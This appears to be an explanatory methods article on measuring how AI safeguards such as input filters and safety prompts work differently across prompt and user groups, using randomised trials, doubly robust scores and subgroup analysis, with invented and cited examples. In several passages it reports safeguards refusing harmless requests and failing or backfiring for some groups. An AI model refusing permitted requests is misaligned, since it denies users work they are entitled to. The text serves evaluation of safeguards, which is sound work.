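# Finding the prompt and user groups for which an AI safeguard fails: doubly robust scores, best linear predictors and classification analysis in randomised safety evaluations

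## What a randomised safeguard evaluation measures and what its average hides

A safeguard is something a developer adds to an AI system to keep it from doing harm. It can be a filter that blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model, a safety prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), or extra training that makes the model refuse such requests. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions "to prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions". Other safeguards protect users, for instance by making a chatbot refer someone in distress to a crisis line.

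A safeguard can lower harm on average and still do nothing, or increase harm, for particular kinds of prompt or user. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. The model might suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. Evaluators can find groups like this with methods from causal machine learning, which economists and statisticians use to study how the effects of medical treatments and social programmes vary from person to person. These methods start from a randomised experiment.

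### Random assignment and potential outcomes

In a randomised safeguard evaluation, the evaluator randomly assigns the safeguard to some units (prompts, conversations, users or versions of a model) and not to others. A judge, either a person or another model, labels each outcome harmful or harmless. The harm rate is the share of harmful outcomes. The safeguard effect is the harm rate with the safeguard minus the harm rate without it, so it is negative when the safeguard reduces harm and positive when it increases harm.

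Without random assignment, the two sets of units usually differ in more than the safeguard. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, give the example of a system that sends hard questions to a large model and easy ones to a small model. The large model can look worse in the logs because it got the harder questions. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used chat logs to estimate whether a refusal makes users give up on a conversation. Users of Koala-13b, an open chatbot, continued 21 percentage points less often after a refusal than after an answer. The gap shrank to 3 points after Kireyev adjusted for the content and riskiness of the prompts. Refusals fall mostly on risky prompts, and people who send those tend to leave early whatever the reply. Comparisons over time can mislead in a similar way. *Safety Nudges* (2026) compares people's behaviour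 across weeks of a trial of on-screen chatbot risk warnings, but treats the changes as descriptive only, because participants may have brought different tasks in different weeks or grown more alert to the study's purpose.

Statisticians use potential outcomes to make the argument for randomisation precise. For each unit $i$, $Y_i(1)$ equals 1 if the outcome would be harmful with the safeguard and 0 if not, and $Y_i(0)$ is defined the same way for the outcome without the safeguard. The safeguard's effect on the unit is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$, which is −1 if the safeguard prevents a harm, +1 if it causes one, and 0 if it makes no difference. Nobody can observe this effect for a unit that goes through only one condition, a limit that Imai (2026), in *Evaluating AI and Machine Learning Algorithms for Causal Inference*, calls the fundamental problem of causal inference.

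Prompts are a partial exception, since an evaluator can send the same prompt twice but can't repeat a real conversation with a real person. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, gave 300 clinical cases to each of four models, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a safety prompt that made the model list the missing evidence before answering. An answer counted as unsafe if it gave a confident diagnosis or treatment plan that the evidence did not support. Of the 1,200 pairs of answers, 348 went from unsafe to safe under the safety prompt, and 52 went from safe to unsafe. Some of those 52 may be due to chance, because model outputs are partly random; Kireyev found identical prompts that the same model refused in one conversation and answered in another.

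A randomised experiment can recover averages. Let $D_i$ be 1 if unit $i$ got the safeguard and 0 if it did not. Among units with $D_i = 1$, the evaluator sees $Y_i(1)$, so their harm rate estimates $E[Y(1) \mid D=1]$. Random assignment makes $D$ independent of each potential outcome, so $E[Y(1) \mid D=1]$ equals $E[Y(1)]$, the harm rate if every unit had the safeguard. Likewise, the harm rate among units without the safeguard estimates $E[Y(0)]$. The difference between the two harm rates therefore estimates the average effect, $E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$.

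The argument also holds inside any group that the evaluator defines by attributes $X$, such as language or topic. That gives the conditional effect:

$$\tau(x) = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x] = E[Y \mid D=1, X=x] - E[Y \mid D=0, X=x].$$

The attributes have to be fixed before the safeguard acts. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) is a non-randomised study of a mass ban on Reddit. It found that the users who stayed became 4.1% less toxic overall, but a small subset became markedly more toxic, particularly people whose activity changed after the ban. That change in activity may be a result of the ban. Nobody could have sorted users by it beforehand, so an average within that subset is not a conditional effect in the sense above.

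### An invented example with four groups

Suppose a company tests a safety prompt on 8,000 conversations, divided into four groups of 2,000. A random half of each group gets the prompt. The numbers are invented, and for now we treat the rates as true rates, with no sampling noise.

| Group | Harm rate without safeguard | Harm rate with safeguard | Safeguard effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short English requests | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
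| Long English conversations | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Swahili conversations | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| English medical questions | 0.04 | 0.08 | +0.04 |
| All conversations | 0.235 | 0.1575 | −0.0775 |

Of the 4,000 conversations without the safeguard, 940 are harmful; of the 4,000 with it, 630 are. The average effect is −0.0775, or about 78 fewer harmful conversations per thousand, which would be enough for most companies to ship the safety prompt. Four-fifths of that reduction comes from short English requests, and the safeguard does not reduce harm for Swahili speakers. On medical questions the harm rate doubles, perhaps because a more cautious model leaves out a warning about mixing two drugs and the judge counts the omission as a harm.

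The average also depends on this mix of conversations. If medical questions made up 80% of traffic and the other groups split the rest equally, the same safety prompt would raise the harm rate by almost one percentage point. A similar difference appears in Kireyev's logs, where a refusal by GPT-4o reduced continued use by 7.6 points in ordinary traffic and by 2.9 points in a pool of riskier prompts, with the same model version and platform.

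Some published results on real safeguards roughly resemble the weaker rows of the table. In Afrasyab's study, the safety prompt cut unsafe answers from 49.3% to 24.7% overall, but only from 64.0% to 57.3% in cases where the model had full information. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller change ran from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 1.8 points, so the effect in those cases may be zero or may be quite useful. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI reported that a later update improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases about harming others. OpenAI did not report the underlying rates, so these improvements are hard to convert into safeguard effects.

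There is less evidence for outright reversal. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, ran simulated groups of ten AI agents and varied how many of them had safety instructions. Adding more agents with these instructions lowered an index of harmful group behaviour in English but raised it in Japanese. The Japanese result was statistically weaker (p = .038) and depended on which model played the agents. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested an input filter that cut the share of harmful prompts the model answered from 73.2% to 2.4%, while refusals of safe prompts rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. The rise in refusals is a reversal only if refusing safe prompts counts as harm, so an evaluation that counts only dangerous answers will miss it.

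### Much remaining harm is different from no effect

Now suppose the company looks only at the conversations that had the safety prompt, as it would if it had already switched the prompt on for everyone. Long English conversations stand out with a harm rate of 0.30, although the safeguard lowers their rate from 0.40. If engineers concluded from the high rate that the safeguard fails for these conversations and removed the prompt, they would add 100 harmful conversations per thousand in this group. Medical questions are the only group in which the safeguard increases harm, but at 0.08 they look like one of the safest.

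The problems need different fixes. Long English conversations need more protection in addition to the current safeguard. For Swahili, the company needs a different or translated safeguard, because the current one has no effect. For medical questions, the company should change or remove the safety prompt.

Afrasyab's four models show how easy it is to make the mistake with real figures. Gemini 3.5 Flash had by far the most unsafe answers under the safety prompt, 50.7%, but that was down from 80.7% without it, the second-largest improvement of the four. Grok 4.3 had the fewest unsafe answers, 5.7%, and the smallest improvement, from 12.0%. This is partly arithmetic, because Grok could not have improved by more than 12 points. Peto (2011) makes the same point about patients in *Current misconception 3*, a short editorial on medical trials: those at low risk cannot have a large absolute benefit.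 In proportional terms Grok did better than Gemini, cutting its unsafe answers by about half against Gemini's 37%. So a small effect in a low-risk group is weak evidence of failure, and the ranking of groups can change with the scale. But the choice between these two scales doesn't change whether an effect is zero or positive, which is a good reason to look for zero and positive effects first.

The units most at risk are not always the ones an intervention helps most. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) analysed experiments with over 53,000 college students, some of whom got reminders to renew their financial aid. In 2017 the reminders raised on-time applications by 6.4 percentage points from a base of 37%. Sending them only to the students least likely to apply, who seemed to need them most, worked very badly. Targeting students with middling chances of applying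 worked best. Safeguards may not follow the same pattern, and the only way to find out is to estimate their effects.

### Why a search through subgroups finds false ones

If we split the data by every recorded attribute to see where the safeguard fails, chance alone will produce apparent failures. Peto retells the standard example, from a trial of aspirin in about 17,000 patients with suspected heart attacks. Aspirin clearly worked, as 804 patients who took it died of vascular causes within a month, against 1,016 in a placebo group of almost the same size. The analysts then divided the patients by star sign and picked out the signs with the least promising results. Aspirin appeared to do nothing for patients born under Libra or Gemini, among whom there were 150 deaths with aspirin and 147 with placebo.

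The chance of such a fluke grows quickly with the number of tests. When there is no real difference, a test at the usual 5% level gives a false positive one time in twenty. In the simulations of *Cumulative subgroup analysis to reduce waste in clinical research for individualised medicine*, testing three irrelevant attributes produced at least one false subgroup about 14% of the time. With twenty independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%, and a chat log can easily contain twenty attributes to test. Registering the tests in advance stops an evaluator from hiding the ones that found nothing, but, as Imai notes, it does not solve the problem of multiple testing, so the registered tests still need a correction.

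Peto advises distrusting subgroup results almost entirely and assuming that the overall proportional benefit applies to everybody, unless there was a strong reason beforehand to expect otherwise. That is plainly right for aspirin and star signs. In the invented example it would be a bad mistake, since the overall reduction of 33% would lead the company to expect a Swahili harm rate of about 0.13 when the true rate is 0.20. There is also more prior reason to expect differences with safeguards than with star signs, because a safety prompt that engineers wrote and tested in English may well be weaker in Swahili. A failing group that no one thought of is harder to deal with. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, object that an evaluator who sticks to pre-registered subgroups misses much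 of what a rich data set could reveal. They instead use machine learning to search one part of the data and test what it finds on another part, which requires a larger sample than estimating the average effect alone.

A doubly robust score is a noisy number for each unit whose average in any group estimates the safeguard's effect in that group. A projection on named attributes is a linear regression of those scores on attributes the evaluator chose in advance. An effect ranking is a machine-learned guess at each unit's conditional effect, good only for ordering the units. The best linear predictor (BLP) test checks whether that ranking is related to the true conditional effects. Sorted group effects (GATES) are the average safeguard effects in slices of the ranking, such as fifths. Classification analysis (CLAN) compares the attributes of units at the two ends of the ranking to describe which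 units the safeguard fails.

### What anyone has published so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a safety evaluation that applies this whole procedure to a safeguard. Frauen and colleagues observe that causal methods are surprisingly rare in language model development generally, so the gap extends beyond safety work.

Kireyev comes nearest. The study computes doubly robust scores for conversations with 15 deployed models and finds that, for about half of the models it can measure precisely, a refusal lowers the chance that the user continues by 3 to 17 percentage points. But it measures continued use, not harm. The refusals also come from ordinary logs, so the result depends on the assumption that the prompt's content and risk score capture everything that matters apart from randomness in the model's sampling. Kireyev reports averages by model and type of traffic,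 with no BLP test, GATES or CLAN. Afrasyab studies a safeguard and corrects the subgroup tests for their number, but the study's design determined the subgroups: the model, the source of the question and the way the question was altered. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a trial of an AI tool that shows people personalised what-if scenarios about policy risks, projects estimated conditional effects on named attributes such as age, income and ideology, and labels the results exploratory. For an example of the full set of tools, one has to look to economics, where Chernozhukov and colleagues used them to ask in which Indian villages a package of incentives and reminders did most for child vaccination.

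## Designing the experiment so that group effects can be estimated

To estimate a safeguard's effect in each group, an evaluator needs units with and without the safeguard in every group, a record of how likely each unit was to get it, and attributes that the safeguard could not have changed. These are easy to arrange in advance but often impossible to fix later. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 recommendations, drawn from fields such as medicine, economics and psychology, for trials that give some people access to AI and withhold it from others. Many also apply to safeguard trials, though nobody has yet checked whether following them improves research.

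### What to assign

The evaluator first chooses the unit that gets the safeguard: a prompt, a conversation, a user, or a group of users such as a school class. An evaluator can switch a filter on or off for each message, but a safety prompt comes at the start of a conversation, so the conversation is usually the smallest sensible unit. If the safeguard is extra training, the evaluator can send some conversations to the retrained model and others to the original, which estimates the effect of that one retrained model. To learn about the training method in general, the evaluator would have to train several models with the method and several without it, and treat each model as a unit, which is expensive.

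Larger units are necessary when the safeguard's effect lasts or spreads. Someone who gets a refusal on Monday may word the request differently on Tuesday, so Tuesday's outcome partly reflects Monday's safeguard. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends choosing a unit that contains such influences. Outcomes that take months to appear also call for larger units. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), an exploratory trial in UK classrooms, measured learning immediately and recommends that later trials keep each student on one type of support throughout. Larger units are fewer, however, and if students in a class resemble each other closely, 8,000 conversations from 50 classes may contain little more information than 50 independent observations.

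### One condition or both

Running every stored test prompt under both conditions gives a more precise estimate than assigning each prompt to one, because comparing a prompt with itself removes the differences between easy and dangerous prompts. For $N$ independent prompts, each run once per condition, the variance of the estimated average effect is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y(1)) + \mathrm{Var}(Y(0)) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y(1), Y(0))}{N}.$$

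The covariance is positive when prompts that draw harmful answers without the safeguard also tend to draw them with it.

Afrasyab's 1,200 pairs of clinical answers show how much running each case under both prompts can help. The share of unsafe answers fell by almost 25 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 1.5 points if we treat the pairs as independent. If Afrasyab had run each case under only one prompt, chosen at random, the standard error would have been about 2.7 points. Doubling the number of answers would alone reduce that to 1.9, and the rest of the reduction comes from pairing. Pairing also simplifies the later analysis, since the score for each case is the difference between its two outcomes.

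Pairing doesn't work for live conversations, because the user's second message depends on the first reply. If the safeguard refuses a request, nobody knows what the user would have typed after an answer. Replaying the stored messages under the other condition doesn't solve this, because they may refer to instructions the model never gave. An evaluator can have another model play the user under both conditions, but this estimates the effect on simulated users.

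People can sometimes take part in both conditions on different tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) had ten participants alternate between biology tasks with language models and tasks without them. This controls for differences in ability between people, but what someone learns from a model on one task may help on the next. The alternation was also fixed in advance rather than random. For outcomes such as whether a student has learned a topic, a student who has been through one condition cannot start afresh in the other.

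### Assignment probabilities and records

Giving the safeguard to half the units usually produces close to the most precise estimates. A company that trusts its safeguard may prefer to withhold it from only 10% of conversations, which also works as long as conversations in every group have some chance of getting the safeguard and some chance of not getting it. If every Swahili conversation gets the safety prompt, the company cannot estimate the prompt's effect in Swahili.

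The probability of getting the safety prompt can differ between groups, but then the evaluator has to log it. Suppose two groups from the invented example, long English conversations and medical questions, have 2,000 conversations each, and the company gives the prompt to 90% of the long conversations and 10% of the medical questions. Of the 2,000 conversations with the prompt, 556 (27.8%) are harmful, compared with 152 (7.6%) of the 2,000 without it. The prompt appears to raise the harm rate by 20 percentage points, but only because it went mostly to the riskier group.

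The logged probabilities fix this. The company divides each harmful outcome by the probability of the condition that its conversation got, so that rare assignments count for more. With the prompt, the long conversations produced 540 harmful outcomes and the medical questions 16, which gives a harm rate of

$$\frac{540/0.9 + 16/0.1}{4000} = 0.19.$$

The same calculation without the prompt gives $(80/0.1 + 72/0.9)/4000 = 0.22$. The difference is −0.03, the true average effect in these two groups.

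Small groups can also be split unevenly between the trial arms by chance. For trials with fewer than 500 participants, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends dividing participants by important attributes and then randomising in blocks within each group. A safeguard evaluator can do this by language and topic, even in larger trials, so that each group of interest is split evenly.

The log should record both the condition each unit was assigned and the condition it received. If a filter times out on long messages and the evaluator moves those conversations to the group without the filter, the two groups no longer differ only by chance. The main analysis should therefore compare units by assigned condition, which statisticians call intention-to-treat analysis.

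The evaluator should also log the model version. A provider may update a model behind an API (the interface through which other programs use it) without telling the evaluator. If both conditions run side by side, the update affects both and the comparison remains fair, but the result is an average over two versions. If all the runs without the safeguard came first, the effect of the update could be mistaken for an effect of the safeguard. Pinning one version avoids both problems where the provider allows it, and the evaluator should pin the judge's version as well. Zhang and colleagues let participants use Claude Opus 4 when it came out halfway through data collection. Only 11% used it, and they found no significant effect on their results.

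### Attributes have to come before the safeguard

Suppose a company tests a filter on 2,000 conversations, 1,000 with it and 1,000 without. In each thousand, 500 are brief questions. In another 300, a user casually tries something risky and leaves if the filter refuses, so these conversations run past ten turns without the filter and end within ten turns with it. The remaining 200 come from persistent users, who go past ten turns with or without the filter. The numbers are again invented. The last two rows regroup the same conversations by their final length.

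| Conversations | Harmful without filter | Harmful with filter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief questions | 50 of 500 (10%) | 45 of 500 (9%) | −1 |
| Casual attempts | 60 of 300 (20%) | 45 of 300 (15%) | −5 |
| Persistent users | 140 of 200 (70%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | −10 |
| All | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 210 of 1,000 (21%) | −4 |
| Ended within ten turns | 50 of 500 (10%) | 90 of 800 (11.25%) | +1.25 |
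| Ran past ten turns | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | +20 |

The filter reduces harm in all three kinds of conversation, but an analyst who groups them by final length will report that it increases harm in both short and long ones. Let $T(1)$ and $T(0)$ be the number of turns a conversation would have with and without the filter. For long conversations, the analyst has computed

$$E[Y(1) \mid T(1) > 10] - E[Y(0) \mid T(0) > 10].$$

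The left-hand average covers only persistent users, while the right-hand one covers both persistent and casual users. Random assignment made the two sets of 1,000 conversations comparable, but sorting them by something the filter changed produced groups that are not.

An evaluator who cares about length can count the turns before the safeguard starts. The "long English conversations" in the earlier example must therefore have already reached, say, twenty turns when the company randomised the safety prompt for the rest of each conversation. Similarly, a classifier that labels topics should read only what the user wrote before the safeguard could act, because if it reads the whole transcript, a refusal may lead it to label a harmless chemistry question "dangerous". The evaluator can run the classifier even a year later, since a label computed from the opening message is still fixed in advance.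 This is a good reason to store opening messages in full.

Published trials of AI often split their results by how participants behaved after random assignment. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to nine combinations of chat mode and conversation type for four weeks. They report that voice chatbots had better outcomes than text for loneliness and emotional dependence, and that these advantages faded with heavier use. But people spent 6.2 minutes a day with the more engaging voice chatbot and 4.4 with the text one, so the chat mode affected who became a heavy user. They also took the starting measure of emotional dependence after participants had used the chatbot for a week. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that learning gains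 from AI access lasted for students who used it as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. But the students who chose to use it as a tutor might have learned more anyway.

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends collecting background data before randomisation, especially on people's experience with AI and their knowledge of the subject, which it predicts will explain most of the variation in effects. It also lists "AI usage patterns" among the subgroups to plan for, but these are safe to use only if they describe usage before the trial.

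### Measuring harm and wrongful refusal

To measure wrongful refusals (refusals of harmless requests) as well as harm, the evaluator has to include harmless requests in the sample. Someone has to label them harmless from the request alone, because a label that depends on the reply has the same problem as final length.

It is better to estimate group effects on harm and on wrongful refusals separately. A safeguard might fail to reduce harm in Swahili and also refuse many harmless Swahili requests, and the single average of a combined score could hide either problem. To combine the outcomes, the evaluator must also decide how many wrongful refusals one prevented harm is worth. *Principles and Guidelines* allows a combined score as the main outcome if the evaluator justifies the weights and registers them beforehand. It also recommends measuring harms with the same instruments in every condition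 and reporting all of them, including those that are not statistically significant.

The evaluator also has to decide when to measure harm. Some harms appear only after the conversation, and users may not notice them, as happened in a school trial of AI tutors.

### The school trial of Bastani and colleagues

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly 1,000 high school students either one of two GPT-4 tutors or no AI. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT, with a short instruction to help with the current maths problem. GPT Tutor's prompt added safeguards. It contained the correct answer, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints but never the full solution.

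The 2024 working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* describes a trial in about fifty classes at a Turkish school, over four 90-minute sessions. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised with whatever help their group had, and then they took an exam without help on closely matching problems. A computer program assigned each class as a whole to one condition for the entire trial. It chose assignments that balanced the groups and fit the timetable, rather than using simple randomisation. The researchers rely on the school's random placement of students into classes, and exclude the honours classes, which the school filled differently, from the main analysis.

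During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than students without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than those without AI, who averaged 32.1 out of 100, a difference of 5.4 points. The GPT Tutor students scored 0.4 points lower, which is indistinguishable from zero. Practice scores alone would not have revealed the harm, and neither would a survey of the students, because the GPT Base group did not think they had learned less.

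The safeguard effect is the difference between GPT Tutor and GPT Base. If we measure harm in marks lost, it is 0.4 − 5.4 = −5.0 points. The safeguards thus removed about nine-tenths of the estimated loss, although the 95% interval for GPT Tutor, calculated from its standard error, runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2. A school deciding whether to adopt the safeguarded tutor at all would instead compare GPT Tutor with no AI, and that comparison shows little difference in exam results.

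The size of the safeguard effect is less certain than these figures imply. They come from a regression that adjusts for earlier grades, teacher, grader and session. The simpler comparison that Bastani and colleagues preregistered puts the gap between the two tutors at 2.8 points, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 5.2. That interval is probably too narrow, because an ordinary test ignores the fact that treatment was assigned by class.

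Bastani and colleagues also tested whether each tutor's effect, compared with no AI, varied with three attributes: earlier grades, private tutoring and hours of self-study. On the exam, none of the six tests was significant at the 5% level. The researchers did not report how the gap between the two tutors varied with these attributes, but subtracting one tutor's coefficient from the other's gives an estimate.

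| Attribute | Group | Safeguard effect on exam marks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier grades | Lower half | −2.8 |
| | Upper half | −7.3 |
| Private tutoring | No | −5.2 |
| | Yes | −4.9 |
| Hours of self-study | Lower half | −4.3 |
| | Upper half | −5.8 |

The safeguards seem to have protected weaker students less than stronger ones. With about fifty classes, this could easily be chance, and the published standard errors are not enough to test it. But it would be important if true, and the researchers could check it with the data they already have.

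Bastani and colleagues planned to include a fourth attribute, earlier experience with generative AI. They rightly dropped it because students filled in the survey throughout the semester, when some had already used the AI tutors. But the same survey asked about private tutoring and study hours, and a student who fell behind after using GPT Base might have hired a tutor or studied more. Of the three remaining attributes, only earlier grades are clearly safe to use, because they came from the previous year.

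### Safeguards that change several things at once

GPT Tutor gave hints instead of answers and had the correct solutions, so either change could have protected students. To look for evidence on which mattered, Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times. It was right only 51% of the time. If its mistakes had misled students, they should have done worse on exam problems that matched the practice problems it often got wrong. The researchers found no evidence of this for reasoning errors and only weak evidence for arithmetic errors. Most students with GPT Base simply asked for the answer or pasted in the question. The hints therefore probably mattered more, but the researchers did not randomise the two changes separately.

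Most safeguards are bundles like this. A safety prompt may make replies shorter, more cautious and more likely to mention a crisis line, all at once. *Principles and Guidelines* advises against bundling AI access with other changes, such as a better interface. One might also worry that a bundle has no single effect to estimate.

Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, show why it does. They treat the whole reply as the treatment, rather than any one feature of it. In a safeguard trial, let $A_i(1)$ be the reply that unit $i$ would get with the safeguard, $A_i(0)$ the reply without it, and $Y_i(a)$ the outcome if the unit gets reply $a$. The average safeguard effect is then

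$$E[Y_i(A_i(1)) - Y_i(A_i(0))].$$

The two replies can differ in many ways. Athey, Imbens and Ji study features that vary among a model's replies, such as friendliness. They estimate the effect of more friendly replies "as the deployed algorithm actually produces" them, including whatever else tends to come with friendliness. A safeguard trial likewise estimates the effect of switching on this safeguard in this system, with everything that it changes, which is the effect a company needs to know when deciding whether to ship the safeguard.

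The effect depends on both the safeguard and the model. With the same safety prompt, a newer model will give different replies, so the effect may differ too. The effect can also vary between groups because the prompt changes their replies differently. It might fail in Swahili, for example, because it hardly changes the replies, or because it changes them in ways that don't prevent harm. Harm rates alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so the evaluator should store the replies.

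An evaluator can find out which part of a bundle works by randomising the parts independently. Three parts make eight combinations, however, and Athey, Imbens and Ji point out that such experiments need large samples and that some combinations make no sense. They propose using the randomness already present in a model's output instead. For each message, the developer logs the reply the user saw, another reply the model could have given, and the relative probability of the two. Analysts can then estimate a feature's effect without a special experiment, but the estimate again includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany that feature.

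### Trials that randomise access to AI

Many of the best-known safety trials randomise access to AI and therefore do not estimate a safeguard effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model the steps of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use language models. In the language model group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference well within chance. The researchers also tested whether the effect on one task, growing cells, varied with reasoning ability or earlier experience of biology or language models, and found no clear differences. The models' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous content, were switched off for everyone, so these results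 measure the effect of access and not of that safeguard.

Zhang and colleagues kept the models' safeguards on. Across their biology tasks, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potential for misuse despite the safeguards. These results are worrying, but no group used the same models without safeguards, so we cannot tell how much difference the safeguards made.

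The experiment has to compare two versions of the same system. A later school trial by Bastani and Chung, described in the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, did this, although it tested a teaching feature, not a safeguard. Both groups had the same AI tutor, and one also got a personalised sequence of questions, which raised final exam results by about 0.15 standard deviations. Hong and colleagues could have estimated a safeguard effect by adding a third group that used the same models with the classifiers switched on.

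## Computing a doubly robust score for each unit

When the experiment ends, the evaluator knows each unit's attributes $X$, condition $D$, outcome $Y$, and probability $p$ of getting the safeguard. The evaluator can combine these with a model that predicts harm to calculate a doubly robust score for the unit. The score builds on a simpler number calculated without predictions.

### The Horvitz–Thompson transform

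The simpler number is the Horvitz–Thompson transform, named after two statisticians who published the idea behind it in 1952. It weights each outcome by the logged probability, one unit at a time:

$$H = Y\,\frac{D-p}{p(1-p)}.$$

The inverse-probability-weighted score equals $Y/p$ for a unit with the safeguard and $-Y/(1-p)$ for a unit without it. When $p = 0.5$, a harmful outcome scores +2 with the safeguard and −2 without it, and a harmless outcome scores 0 either way.

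Let $h_1(x)$ and $h_0(x)$ be the true harm rates with and without the safeguard among units with attributes $x$. Such a unit gets the safeguard with probability $p$, so the average of the transform is

$$E[H \mid X=x] = p\,\frac{h_1(x)}{p} - (1-p)\,\frac{h_0(x)}{1-p} = h_1(x) - h_0(x),$$

which is the conditional effect $\tau(x)$. The transform is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average is right apart from chance error.

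That chance error can be large. Abadie, Ghadiri and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Regression-Adjusted Estimation of Average Treatment Effects in Randomized Controlled Trials*, derive its exact variance when each unit is assigned independently at random. At $p = 0.5$, the variance of a unit's transform is the squared sum of its two potential outcomes, $(Y_i(1) + Y_i(0))^2$. The safeguard has no effect on a conversation that turns harmful with or without it, yet that conversation scores +2 or −2, with a variance of 4. A conversation that the safeguard protects scores 0 or −2, with a variance of 1. The scores are therefore noisiest for the harmful conversations that the safeguard fails to change, which are the ones the evaluator most wants to study.

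In the invented example, the 2,000 long English conversations have harm rates of 0.40 without the safeguard and 0.30 with it. If a coin flip decides whether each conversation gets the safeguard, the variance of the transform is 1.39 and the standard error of its average is 2.6 percentage points. Subtracting one observed harm rate from the other has a smaller standard error of 2.1 points. As *Reweighting the RCT for generalization* (2022) points out, subtraction is the Horvitz–Thompson method with $p$ replaced by the share of units that actually got the safeguard. This corrects for chance imbalances, such as 1,030 conversations with the safeguard and 970 without. Assigning the safeguard to exactly half the group would prevent these imbalances, but the evaluator will want to examine groups that nobody balanced in advance.

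The noise depends on how the evaluator codes the outcome. With the same data, recording harmless conversations as 1 and harmful ones as 0, then reversing the sign of the result, would raise the variance from 1.39 to 2.59. Adding the same constant to both potential outcomes changes the noise but not the effect, so it makes sense to look for a constant that reduces the noise.

### Adding predicted harm rates

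The doubly robust score uses a prediction of the outcome for this purpose. Suppose a model predicts, from a unit's attributes, a harm rate $m_1$ with the safeguard and $m_0$ without it. Let $m_D$ be the prediction for the condition the unit received. The score is

$$S = m_1 - m_0 + \frac{D-p}{p(1-p)}\,(Y - m_D).$$

It starts from the predicted effect, $m_1 - m_0$, and adds a correction based on how far the outcome differed from the prediction.

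For long English conversations, let $p = 0.5$, $m_1 = 0.30$ and $m_0 = 0.40$, so the predicted effect is −0.10. A harmful conversation with the safeguard scores $-0.10 + 2(1 - 0.30) = 1.30$. The table gives all four possible scores and the expected number of conversations with each.

| Condition and outcome | Conversations | Horvitz–Thompson transform | Doubly robust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| With safeguard, harmful | 300 | 2 | 1.30 |
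| With safeguard, harmless | 700 | 0 | −0.70 |
| Without safeguard, harmful | 400 | −2 | −1.30 |
| Without safeguard, harmless | 600 | 0 | 0.70 |

With the safeguard, the scores average $0.3 \times 1.30 - 0.7 \times 0.70 = -0.10$. Without it, they average $-0.4 \times 1.30 + 0.6 \times 0.70 = -0.10$. Both averages match the true effect. The effect on a single conversation can only be −1, 0 or 1, so a score such as 1.30 or −0.70 can't be read as a finding about one conversation.

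The predictions here were exactly right, but they don't have to be. For any predictions fixed without using the unit's own assignment or outcome,

$$\begin{aligned} E[S \mid X=x] &= m_1 - m_0 + p\,\frac{h_1 - m_1}{p} - (1-p)\,\frac{h_0 - m_0}{1-p} \\ &= m_1 - m_0 + (h_1 - m_1) - (h_0 - m_0) \\ &= h_1 - h_0. \end{aligned}$$

The predictions cancel at every value of $x$, however inaccurate they are, so they also cancel in the average over any group that the evaluator defines by attributes.

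Suppose a very inaccurate model predicts harm rates of 0.90 with the safeguard and 0.10 without it. The scores then average −0.40 among conversations with the safeguard and +0.20 among those without it. Both averages are wrong, but the average over the two halves is still the correct −0.10. The evaluator therefore needs to average the scores over both conditions, not just one.

Bad predictions do affect the noise. At $p = 0.5$, the variance of the score among units with the same attributes is

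$$2h_1(1-h_1) + 2h_0(1-h_0) + (h_1 - m_1 + h_0 - m_0)^2.$$

For the long English group, this is 0.90 with correct predictions and 0.99 with the badly wrong ones, whose errors partly offset each other. A model that always predicts harm gives 2.59, worse than the 1.39 from using no model.

### What the predictions add

A variance of 0.90 gives a standard error of 2.1 points for 2,000 conversations, the same as we would get by subtracting one harm rate from the other. The model adds nothing to that simple comparison if it predicts the same rates for every conversation in a group, so it helps only when it can tell those conversations apart.

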